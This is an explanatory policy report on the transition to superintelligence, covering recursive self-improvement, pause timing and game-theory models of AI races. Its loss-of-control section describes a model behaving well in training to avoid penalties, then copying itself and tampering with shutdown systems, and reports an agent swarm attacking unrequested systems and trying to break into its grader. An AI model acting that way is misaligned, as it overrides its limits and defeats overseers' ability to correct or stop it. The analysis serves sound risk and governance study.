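# The Transition to Superintelligence: Which Policy and Coordination Choices Matter Most, and How to Tell When to Make Them

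## The transition, the actors and the choices open to them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. It would beat the best specialists at drug design, contract law, military planning and building further AI systems, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. The transition begins when AI does much of AI research and ends when superintelligence exists and its effects are largely settled, for example when it is clear who controls it and which countries share in the proceeds. A fairly small number of people in a handful of companies and governments will make most of the decisions that shape this period. Some of those decisions will matter far more than others, and some will be useless if they are made a year too late.

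The transition starts because AI models can help build AI models. Recursive self-improvement is the use of models to build better models, which then do the same, and it comes in degrees. At the low end, an engineer asks a model to speed up the code that trains its successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the far end as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

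An intelligence explosion is the very rapid growth in ability that could follow. If a developer needed twelve months to build one generation of models, and each generation halved the time the next one took, four generations would arrive in twenty-two and a half months instead of four years. If the halving continued indefinitely, infinitely many generations would arrive within two years, so something has to stop it. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once models wrote most of the code.

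Even a limited intelligence explosion would be a shock. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, the total would grow at close to the AI rate, and they expect a century of technological progress in under a decade. Fields that depend on slow or costly experiments would gain less. They worry that people would have too little time to make decisions, because human deliberation would hardly speed up at all. At ten times the historical pace, for example, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

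As of December 2026, the transition is in its early stages. AI models work as agents, running code and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that one Claude model could handle software tasks of at least 16 hours. People still set the direction. As of June, Anthropic's models ran well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled researchers but were much worse at choosing goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that progress has accelerated drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI plays a growing part in building the next generation. Forecasters still disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive.

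### Loss of control and concentration of power

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer direct or stop them. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that some definitions count any loss of reliable oversight, while stricter ones apply only when no clear path back to control remains.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how developers might lose control of a model. Developers now rely on people to spot bad behaviour in a model and penalise it in training, which works as long as those people can tell good behaviour from bad. A model more capable than the people judging it could behave well throughout training because it had worked out that bad behaviour would be penalised. By the time anyone noticed, it might have copied itself widely and tampered with the systems meant to shut it down. In *AI Behind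 Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) are particularly concerned about such a model doing AI research inside the company that made it, where it could gain access and resources unobserved.

A mild version of the problem has already occurred. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its makers' intentions, could take over much of the internet. The incident is good evidence that agents can depart seriously from what they were asked to do, but the catastrophe Amodei fears is his extrapolation from it.

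Concentration of power is a danger even if AI does exactly as it is told. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse or defect. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. They expect people to attempt to seize power before AI does, since a takeover is easier with willing humans on the inside. AI could also leave some countries militarily outmatched. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He thinks neither companies nor governments can safely hold such a technology without checks on them.

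Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. A single project far ahead of everyone else could go slowly and check its work without losing its lead, which lowers the risk of losing control, but it would also hold more power than anyone has ever had.

### Who can decide what

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, make most of the decisions today. They choose what to train, which safeguards to add, who may use the result and what to publish about it. They cannot choose how their rivals behave, and their leads over those rivals are short. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, measured in time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more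 than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Staff at these companies can decide whether to keep working there. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could form a union and collectively refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain red lines. They add that researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. Each choice has its own critical window, the period when people know enough to make it well and can still change the outcome. In this case, researchers need to know enough about what is coming to draw sensible red lines, and they need to draw them while their employers still depend on them.

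Unlike companies and their staff, governments can compel developers to act. The United States already restricts the export of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to regulate the most powerful models as it does airliners, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block or reverse a release. California and New York require frontier developers to send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that neither state's law gives officials an independent way to verify them. The Chinese government has regulated generative AI services since 2023. Its most important decision may be whether to join the United States in limiting the pace of development. On that subject, the two governments have so far got little further than an incident hotline and an agreement to keep talking.

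Outside evaluators such as METR have no power to give orders, so their influence depends on what they know and whom they may tell. An embedded evaluator has roughly the same access to a developer's staff, data and systems as an employee, and so can check how a model is being trained as well as how the finished model behaves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and regards embedding them as the step that would make a promise to slow down verifiable.

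### Sharing information, coordinating and timing

The choices open to these actors fall into three families. The first is information sharing. A developer can disclose safety techniques to its rivals, incidents to a regulator, and the results of risk tests to the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts on published safety methods spreading between companies, so that a careful developer would lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. Officials depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

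Actors coordinate when each ties its conduct to that of the others. Coordination matters because restraint by one company achieves little. Anthropic concedes that a single developer could pause immediately, but argues that this would mainly change who leads. An effective pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides whether those conditions have been met.

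How much coordination the transition requires depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe, and informed people disagree widely about that. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on Lifland's view an international deal is probably unavoidable. If Amodei is right, the democracies could do much of what is needed among themselves.

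Timing is the family of choices that people most often blur, because they speak of "slowing AI" as if it were one act. A developer makes three separate decisions about any model: when to train it, when to start using it inside the company, and when to release it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Suppose a company gives its engineers a new model in March and sells it to the public in September. For six months the model can write code, run experiments and help to build its successor while outsiders know almost nothing about it. It may also run with fewer restrictions than the version sold to customers. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system may have permission to launch training runs.

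Delaying a release does not by itself slow recursive self-improvement. It protects the public from misuse of the model, which may be reason enough to delay, but the research continues, and a company that withholds its best model while using it heavily in-house may well extend its lead. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release for this reason. Delaying internal use affects the research directly. Delaying training takes effect even earlier, but it forgoes everything the model would have been useful for, including safety work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

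Laws have mostly focused on release, the easiest of the three to see. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let regulators act only against systems released outside the company, however capable its internal systems were. Such a rule gives a developer a reason not to release. Stix and colleagues think competition does too, because the company furthest ahead gains most from automating its own research. They expect that some of the most advanced systems may only ever be used inside the companies that built them.

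### Four tests of how much a choice matters

One test of a choice's importance is how much it would change the outcome. Another is whether anyone could reverse it. A third is whether it can wait, since a decision that will be just as open next year, and better informed, doesn't need to be made now. The last is whether anyone can carry it out. These tests often conflict. A single company could start a pause tomorrow, for example, but that would change little. A pause with a large effect would require rival governments to trust each other's inspections.

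Developers routinely have to decide whether to publish a better way to train models that their researchers have found. This decision illustrates how the tests work.

The size of the effect depends on what the method does. Suppose it halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for 2025 show effective training compute (raw computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) growing more than tenfold a year. At that rate a doubling takes about three and a half months, which is roughly the whole lead of one American company over the next. A rival that had already found the method would gain nothing, and because progress has since sped up, a doubling probably saves less time now. If the method instead makes models less prone to deceive, publishing it improves rivals' models in a way that everyone should want. Many methods do some of both,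 because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

A company can publish a secret method at any time but can't take it back afterwards, which favours waiting whenever the effects of publishing are in doubt. Waiting can also do harm when the method is a safety method, because every model that a competitor trains in the meantime goes without it. A technique for safer pretraining published in December 2026 could still shape the model Anthropic plans to start in January. If it were published in March, it might not be used until the model after that.

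Publishing a method is especially feasible because one company can do it in an afternoon, without a treaty, a new law or anyone else's consent. Keeping a method secret is harder than it looks, since researchers change jobs and rivals may discover it independently.

The tests therefore favour publishing a method early if it only makes models safer, and withholding it if it only makes them cheaper to train, at least until someone has worked out who would gain. Anyone who fears concentration of power more than loss of control could still object to withholding, because every efficiency gain that the leading company keeps to itself adds to its lead.

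## Arguments about when action has the most effect

Whether a choice can wait depends largely on how much people will learn in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gives the basic reason for patience in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The further off such a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might then discover that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

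Some kinds of work benefit from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. Skills and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner, and Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting supporters could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research with many successive stages also needs to start early, because extra staff in the final year can't make up for missing stages. Ord is least sure of this last point.

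In 2014, Ord advised building up people, money and influence and leaving most direct work for later. This assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of experts, the median respondent had expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and a subgroup of leading researchers had said 2050. If only a year or two is left, the same reasoning leads to nearly the opposite advice, because new recruits would barely have finished training and the danger would be close enough to study directly. Nobody knows how much time is left, and in *Broad Timelines* Ord argues that people should plan around that uncertainty rather than wait for it to be resolved.

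MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, makes a more ambitious case for patience. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a person could do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it. This depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in this sense. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money, worth 1 unit if the choice is right and nothing otherwise, and someone in the future would have an 80% chance. The donor should pass the money on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units of expected value.

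MacAskill doubts that people alive now are among the most influential ever. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion before considering any evidence. He thinks informal arguments about AI are far too weak to overcome those odds. Knowledge also keeps improving, which helps later people spend money better. An educated European in 1600, who believed in werewolves, would have done better to save philanthropic money for the present than to spend it.

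MacAskill thinks the best counterargument is that growth is unusually fast. An economy growing at 2% a year would, after 10,000 years, produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace can't last. People are also more likely to discover a technology that decides the future during a period of rapid invention than at most other times. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition is ambiguous and criticises both of his arguments for doubt.

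Even if MacAskill is right, his argument has few implications for the transition, because it concerns resources that people can save, such as money a donor could leave to the next century. A developer can't save a six-month lead for next year, and researchers can't save the bargaining power they have while employers still need them. His reasoning about information does apply over shorter periods. A regulator who would decide better in June than in January should wait until June if the decision will still be open then.

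### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who studied how societies govern technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change in its early years, but nobody then knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, change has often become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but no one could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but cars are hard to change because so many other things depend on them.

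*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. He had little faith in better forecasting, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little cost. Croy objects that flexibility is expensive, and that people cannot estimate the expense when they don't know what effects to prepare for. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy also doubts that people usually know so little, since they could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908. Where people do know very little, he recommends pursuing several lines of development at once and making sure that some are easy to correct.

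AI in 2026 is closer to the electric car, because people have already identified its main dangers and mild versions of some have occurred. Collingridge's remedy suits many of the decisions that remain. For example, a government could set a waiting period after training during which a developer may not use a model to improve later ones, and could lift it within days if it proved pointless. The remedy fails for a decision that leads to loss of control, because nobody could correct anything afterwards.

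Policymakers may also have to act before the evidence is available. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool, where damage could spread so fast that regulators would need to intervene before it had fully appeared. The paper also suggests that the case for forceful intervention in such systems may weaken over time.

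### The price of waiting

The following example, invented for this report along with its numbers, tests how likely being too late has to be before waiting stops making sense. Taking a safety measure always loses 1 point, and it gains 4 points if the danger is real, which has a 50% chance. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, but carries a chance x that the measure will come too late to work.

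Acting now has a 50% chance of bringing a 4-point benefit and uses 1 point either way, so its expected value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 point. Someone who waits adopts the measure only if the danger turns out to be real, and then gains a net 3 points if there is still time. If x is the chance that it will be too late, the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × (1 − x) × 3. The two values are equal at x = 1/3, so acting now is better only if the risk of being too late is greater than that.

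If there is no risk of acting too late, waiting is worth 1.5 points. The extra half point is the value of the information, and it comes from skipping the measure in the half of cases where there is no danger.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the other numbers. If the danger has an 80% chance of being real, acting now becomes the better choice once x passes 1 in 12. If the chance stays at 50% but the measure would save 20 points, the figure is 1 in 19. If the chance is 50% and the measure saves 4 points but does 2 points of harm, acting now is worth nothing, and waiting is better unless it is certain to be too late. This explains much of the disagreement about AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will estimate enormous savings, so even a small risk of acting too late will outweigh whatever they might learn by waiting. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be ruinous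 can agree with them about how quickly the chance to act is disappearing and still prefer to wait.

A third option is to prepare now and then wait. At x = 1/2, waiting without preparing is worth only 0.75 points, so acting now is better. But suppose that drafting a law and training inspectors today lowers the total by 0.2 points and cuts x to 1/10. Preparing and then waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.15 points, which is more than either acting now or waiting unprepared. Croy's objection applies here too, since nobody knows exactly what such preparation costs or how far it lowers the risk. Still, it would surely cost much less than idling a frontier developer.

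### Whether waiting will settle the question

The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that it will, at least for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

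Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people can leave without embarrassment because they know everyone else has heard it too. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for AGI, and that people will keep arguing about whether the warning signs are real until AGI is running.

He adds that even the people closest to an invention often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases show that a breakthrough can be very near even when experts doubt it. Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were so wrong, so they can't show how often experts are right.

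If he is correct, the arithmetic above changes. A person who learns nothing by waiting faces the same 50% odds later, with less chance of acting in time, so any risk of being too late is a reason to act now. If waiting has an even chance of settling the question, and the person would still act if it stayed unsettled, the break-even risk of being too late falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 5.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks alarms don't work like this even for fires. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks embarrassment slows people down, but that they usually escape danger anyway because evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few individuals are willing to look silly first.

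The events of 2026 fit Grace's account somewhat better. Over a few months, Amodei became convinced that AI companies must slow down, citing faster progress and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Neither was an unmistakable alarm, and he concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss. But forecasters still disagree widely about when superintelligence will come, much as Yudkowsky expected. Most of the choices in the transition don't require everyone to agree, and a few company heads and two governments could do a great deal if they were convinced in time.

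### How windows open and close

Some people accept that the danger is real but would put off most of the work because they expect superintelligence to do it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, accepts this argument for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, has limited value if AI will soon search far faster. But the paper argues that other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. If a group used moderately capable AI to seize a country, it would also control the more capable AI that followed, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

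In other cases, the chance to deal with a late problem comes early. The norms governments are now setting on autonomous weapons may determine who later has a drone army. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives also usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may well be in charge when it ends.

If either the United States or China might reach superintelligence first, they can strike a bargain to share its benefits only while neither knows which will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, so both countries could gain by promising beforehand to share. The winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. It might also have no reason to keep a promise it had already signed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse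 admit that making such promises credible is very hard. If nobody can solve that problem, the bargain isn't really available now either.

Action is most effective when people know enough to choose well, have the tools to carry out the choice, and have the political support to make it last. These conditions seldom occur together. A government might understand the case for limiting training runs before it can detect them, or it might have inspectors ready but lack a majority for sending them in. Political support is especially hard to time, because a series of modest advances may never produce a moment when everyone agrees that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

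Irreversible steps immediately end the chance to act. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can't recall the copies. When a company loses its lead, that chance also ends, but less visibly, because a company level with its rivals can't spare even a week for safety tests. Power becomes entrenched, and harder to limit, as people find out who stands to gain from it. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today on a rule that no small group should be able to take over the government. Once particular people can see that they might be in that group, they have a reason to block the rule and perhaps the means to do it.

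### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, an approach he called differential technological development. It is a more selective way to preserve time for action than slowing everything down. Bostrom assumes that, unless research more or less stops, someone will eventually develop every important capability that is possible. Refusing to develop a technology then only postpones it, but the order in which technologies arrive can still matter enormously. For example, a fast method of making vaccines is worth much more if it arrives before engineered viruses do.

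Bostrom also distinguishes risks that accumulate over time from risks that come from a single step. Each year without a defence against asteroids adds a little to the chance of a catastrophic impact. The danger of building superintelligence comes mostly from the step itself, so it depends on how well prepared people are when they take it. Delay helps if they use the time to prepare, but it also prolongs their exposure to other risks. Bostrom modelled this trade-off in 2026.

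MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a similar idea within AI. They think the order in which AI applications arrive is far from fixed, because it depends on which projects happen to win major investment inside the labs. They want developers to build tools early on for forecasting, checking arguments and advising officials, so that decision-makers are already using them when the intelligence explosion begins.

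Following Bostrom's advice requires someone to judge in advance which technologies are protective, and Collingridge distrusted that kind of prediction. For example, training models on human feedback was partly a safety technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Holding back a dangerous technology also achieves little if rivals keep developing it, so speeding up protective technologies is much more practical.

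Reasoning about order can even favour speeding up the dangerous research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden jump later, so the intelligence explosion would start sooner but unfold more gradually. That might be true, but faster progress would also leave people less time to prepare, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell beforehand which effect would be larger. AI is also already speeding up its own development, so the start can't be brought forward by much.

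### Whether 2023 was too early to slow down

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. He compares trying to solve their alignment problems to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He regards today's models, by contrast, as an almost endless source of insight into how alignment goes wrong.

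This is Ord's point about nearsightedness applied to a pause, and it is persuasive as far as technical research goes. A pause in 2023 would also have delayed the models that researchers now learn from. A one-year pause might delay superintelligence by about a year whether it came then or now, but researchers would have far better models to study during a pause now. Yudkowsky rightly says that useful safety work was possible even in 2016, citing a paper Amodei co-wrote that year, but that work didn't require a pause.

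The argument is weaker for the other work people could have done with the time. Amodei's own plan calls for evaluators embedded in every frontier company, government support for coordination that is legally difficult at present, and agreements with authoritarian states that each side can verify. None of this work required a model that could deceive people, and all of it is slow. It has probably become harder since 2023 because far more money and far more customers now depend on rapid progress, which fits the pattern Collingridge described.

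The value of studying current models also doesn't explain why the waiting should end in 2026. Next year's models will be more informative still, just as those of 2024 were more informative than those of 2023. The difference now is the risk of being late. If Amodei is even roughly right about how soon a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, another year of waiting carries a very high x. His case for slowing down now depends at least as much on that forecast as on how informative current models are.

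Developers are still able to slow down, but one good outcome is poor evidence that the risk of waiting was small. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, as Anthropic trained frontier models throughout the three years at issue.

In 2023 it was probably too early to stop training AI models for the sake of alignment research, but not too early to prepare to stop. A government that had started training inspectors that year would have them now, and would have lost very little if the danger had turned out to be imaginary.

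## Game-theory models of AI races: secrecy, openness and cooperation

A developer that decides to slow down still has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its models of AI races can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because nobody has measured most of their inputs, but they can be used to test intuitions. One of the earliest models contradicted the common view that rivals behave more safely when they know more about each other.

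### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

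Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, teams' abilities differ by up to 10 points, and a team that drops every precaution gains 1 point. If µ is 1, abilities differ by at most 1 point, so the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own.

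Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

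s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising its safety to 0.6 would also lower its payoff, to 0.243. If both teams chose complete safety, each would double its payoff to 0.5. But either team could then get 0.536 by cutting its safety to 0.9, so the arrangement would not hold without some way of enforcing it.

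In the formula, adding teams or enmity raises the danger. With five teams instead of two, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. If there are two teams and their enmity is only 0.5, they choose complete safety, because losing to a careful rival is less bad.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Now suppose each team knows only its own ability. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its ability. Weak teams take more risk because they would almost certainly lose otherwise. The more able team still wins, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak.

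If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.7, and enmity (e) is 1, so a team gets nothing by losing. The second team can win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is better for it than losing, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.5. At lower enmity, the second team would rather let a careful leader win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore dangerous even between two very able teams.

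These are the chances of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No abilities known | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but it is no longer an option. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that research groups were ignorant of their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now know a good deal about what their models can do, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

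Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on the conditions. In the last row, where ability matters little and the teams are only half hostile, openness is safer. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the winner is weak only if every team is weak.

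The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state half a point ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10. Cutting corners gains little in a race that luck mostly decides, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

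Luck can also change whether openness or secrecy is safer. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below (a higher m means luck matters less). Openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to drop their precautions if they discover they are close. The second effect dominates only if small leads decide the race.

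Nobody knows the value of m for superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe it is high when they expect research to move quickly, as frontier developers do. If so, showing rivals in an AI race how close they are may do harm. But secrecy can also lead a state to take risks because it fears it is behind, even if it is not. They cite the Soviet Union's boasts about its missiles in 1957. The United States could not check these claims and responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper offers one historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance, which illustrates the model but hardly tests it.

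They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness. With full enmity, equal shares of the risk and no knowledge of abilities, the equilibrium safety level is half what it is when only the winner's precautions matter, except where the maximum safety level of 1 limits the result. This version seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place can also lose control of a model.

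### Which kinds of openness help

In these models, information means knowledge of how capable each developer is, but developers can disclose many other things. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) favours almost any kind of openness in the short term, because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. He makes an exception for things like the code of autonomous weapons. His long-term assessment depends on what developers disclose.

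Sharing source code and scientific results looks mostly harmful in the long term. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could add it and still be first, but one with a month's lead could not. The same problem would arise if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In the race model, publishing code narrows the spread of abilities and adds teams, and both usually raise the risk.

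Publishing code also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, which Bostrom counts in its favour. But he worries that a world with many independent powers could not coordinate if, say, a devastating microbe turned out to be cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. He tentatively concludes that the political effects are also negative if the aim is to reduce existential risk. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept his whole analysis and still publish, since openness may bring the benefits of superintelligence while those people are alive.

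Bostrom mentions data but doesn't assess it separately. His reasoning about code suggests that publishing data would spread benefits in the short term and make the race closer later, because data would be among the few advantages left once everybody shared the same algorithms.

He is most confident about openness on safety methods, which he calls "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its performance, because performance is easier to test. Outsiders help correct that bias, and they may care more about safety because they have less to gain from speed.

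Openness about capabilities has both benefits and risks in the long term. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and shows a government when it would have to step in to take control of a project. It may also intensify the race, as the models above suggest. Openness about goals, plans and governance is good in the short and long term, because a rival that expects to benefit from the winner's success has less reason to cut corners on safety. Bostrom suggests that developers could hold one another's shares or set up joint research ventures, which amounts to lowering e.

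He adds, however, that a project could begin open and close later with little loss of safety, because anything published long before superintelligence would have spread by then anyway. But openness that a developer can end at will isn't a credible promise to share the benefits. Now that AI is speeding up its own development, developers can mostly no longer justify openness by saying that the critical period is far off.

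### Rivals that can watch and respond

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

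The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from a position that is still safe. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these boundaries, both pacing and all-out racing are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

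The quantity 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets from racing. Each step is worth α − β to a firm if its rival takes the same step, so below the lower boundary growth is worth the danger even when neither firm pulls ahead. A step is worth α if the rival's progress is fixed, so above the upper boundary a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

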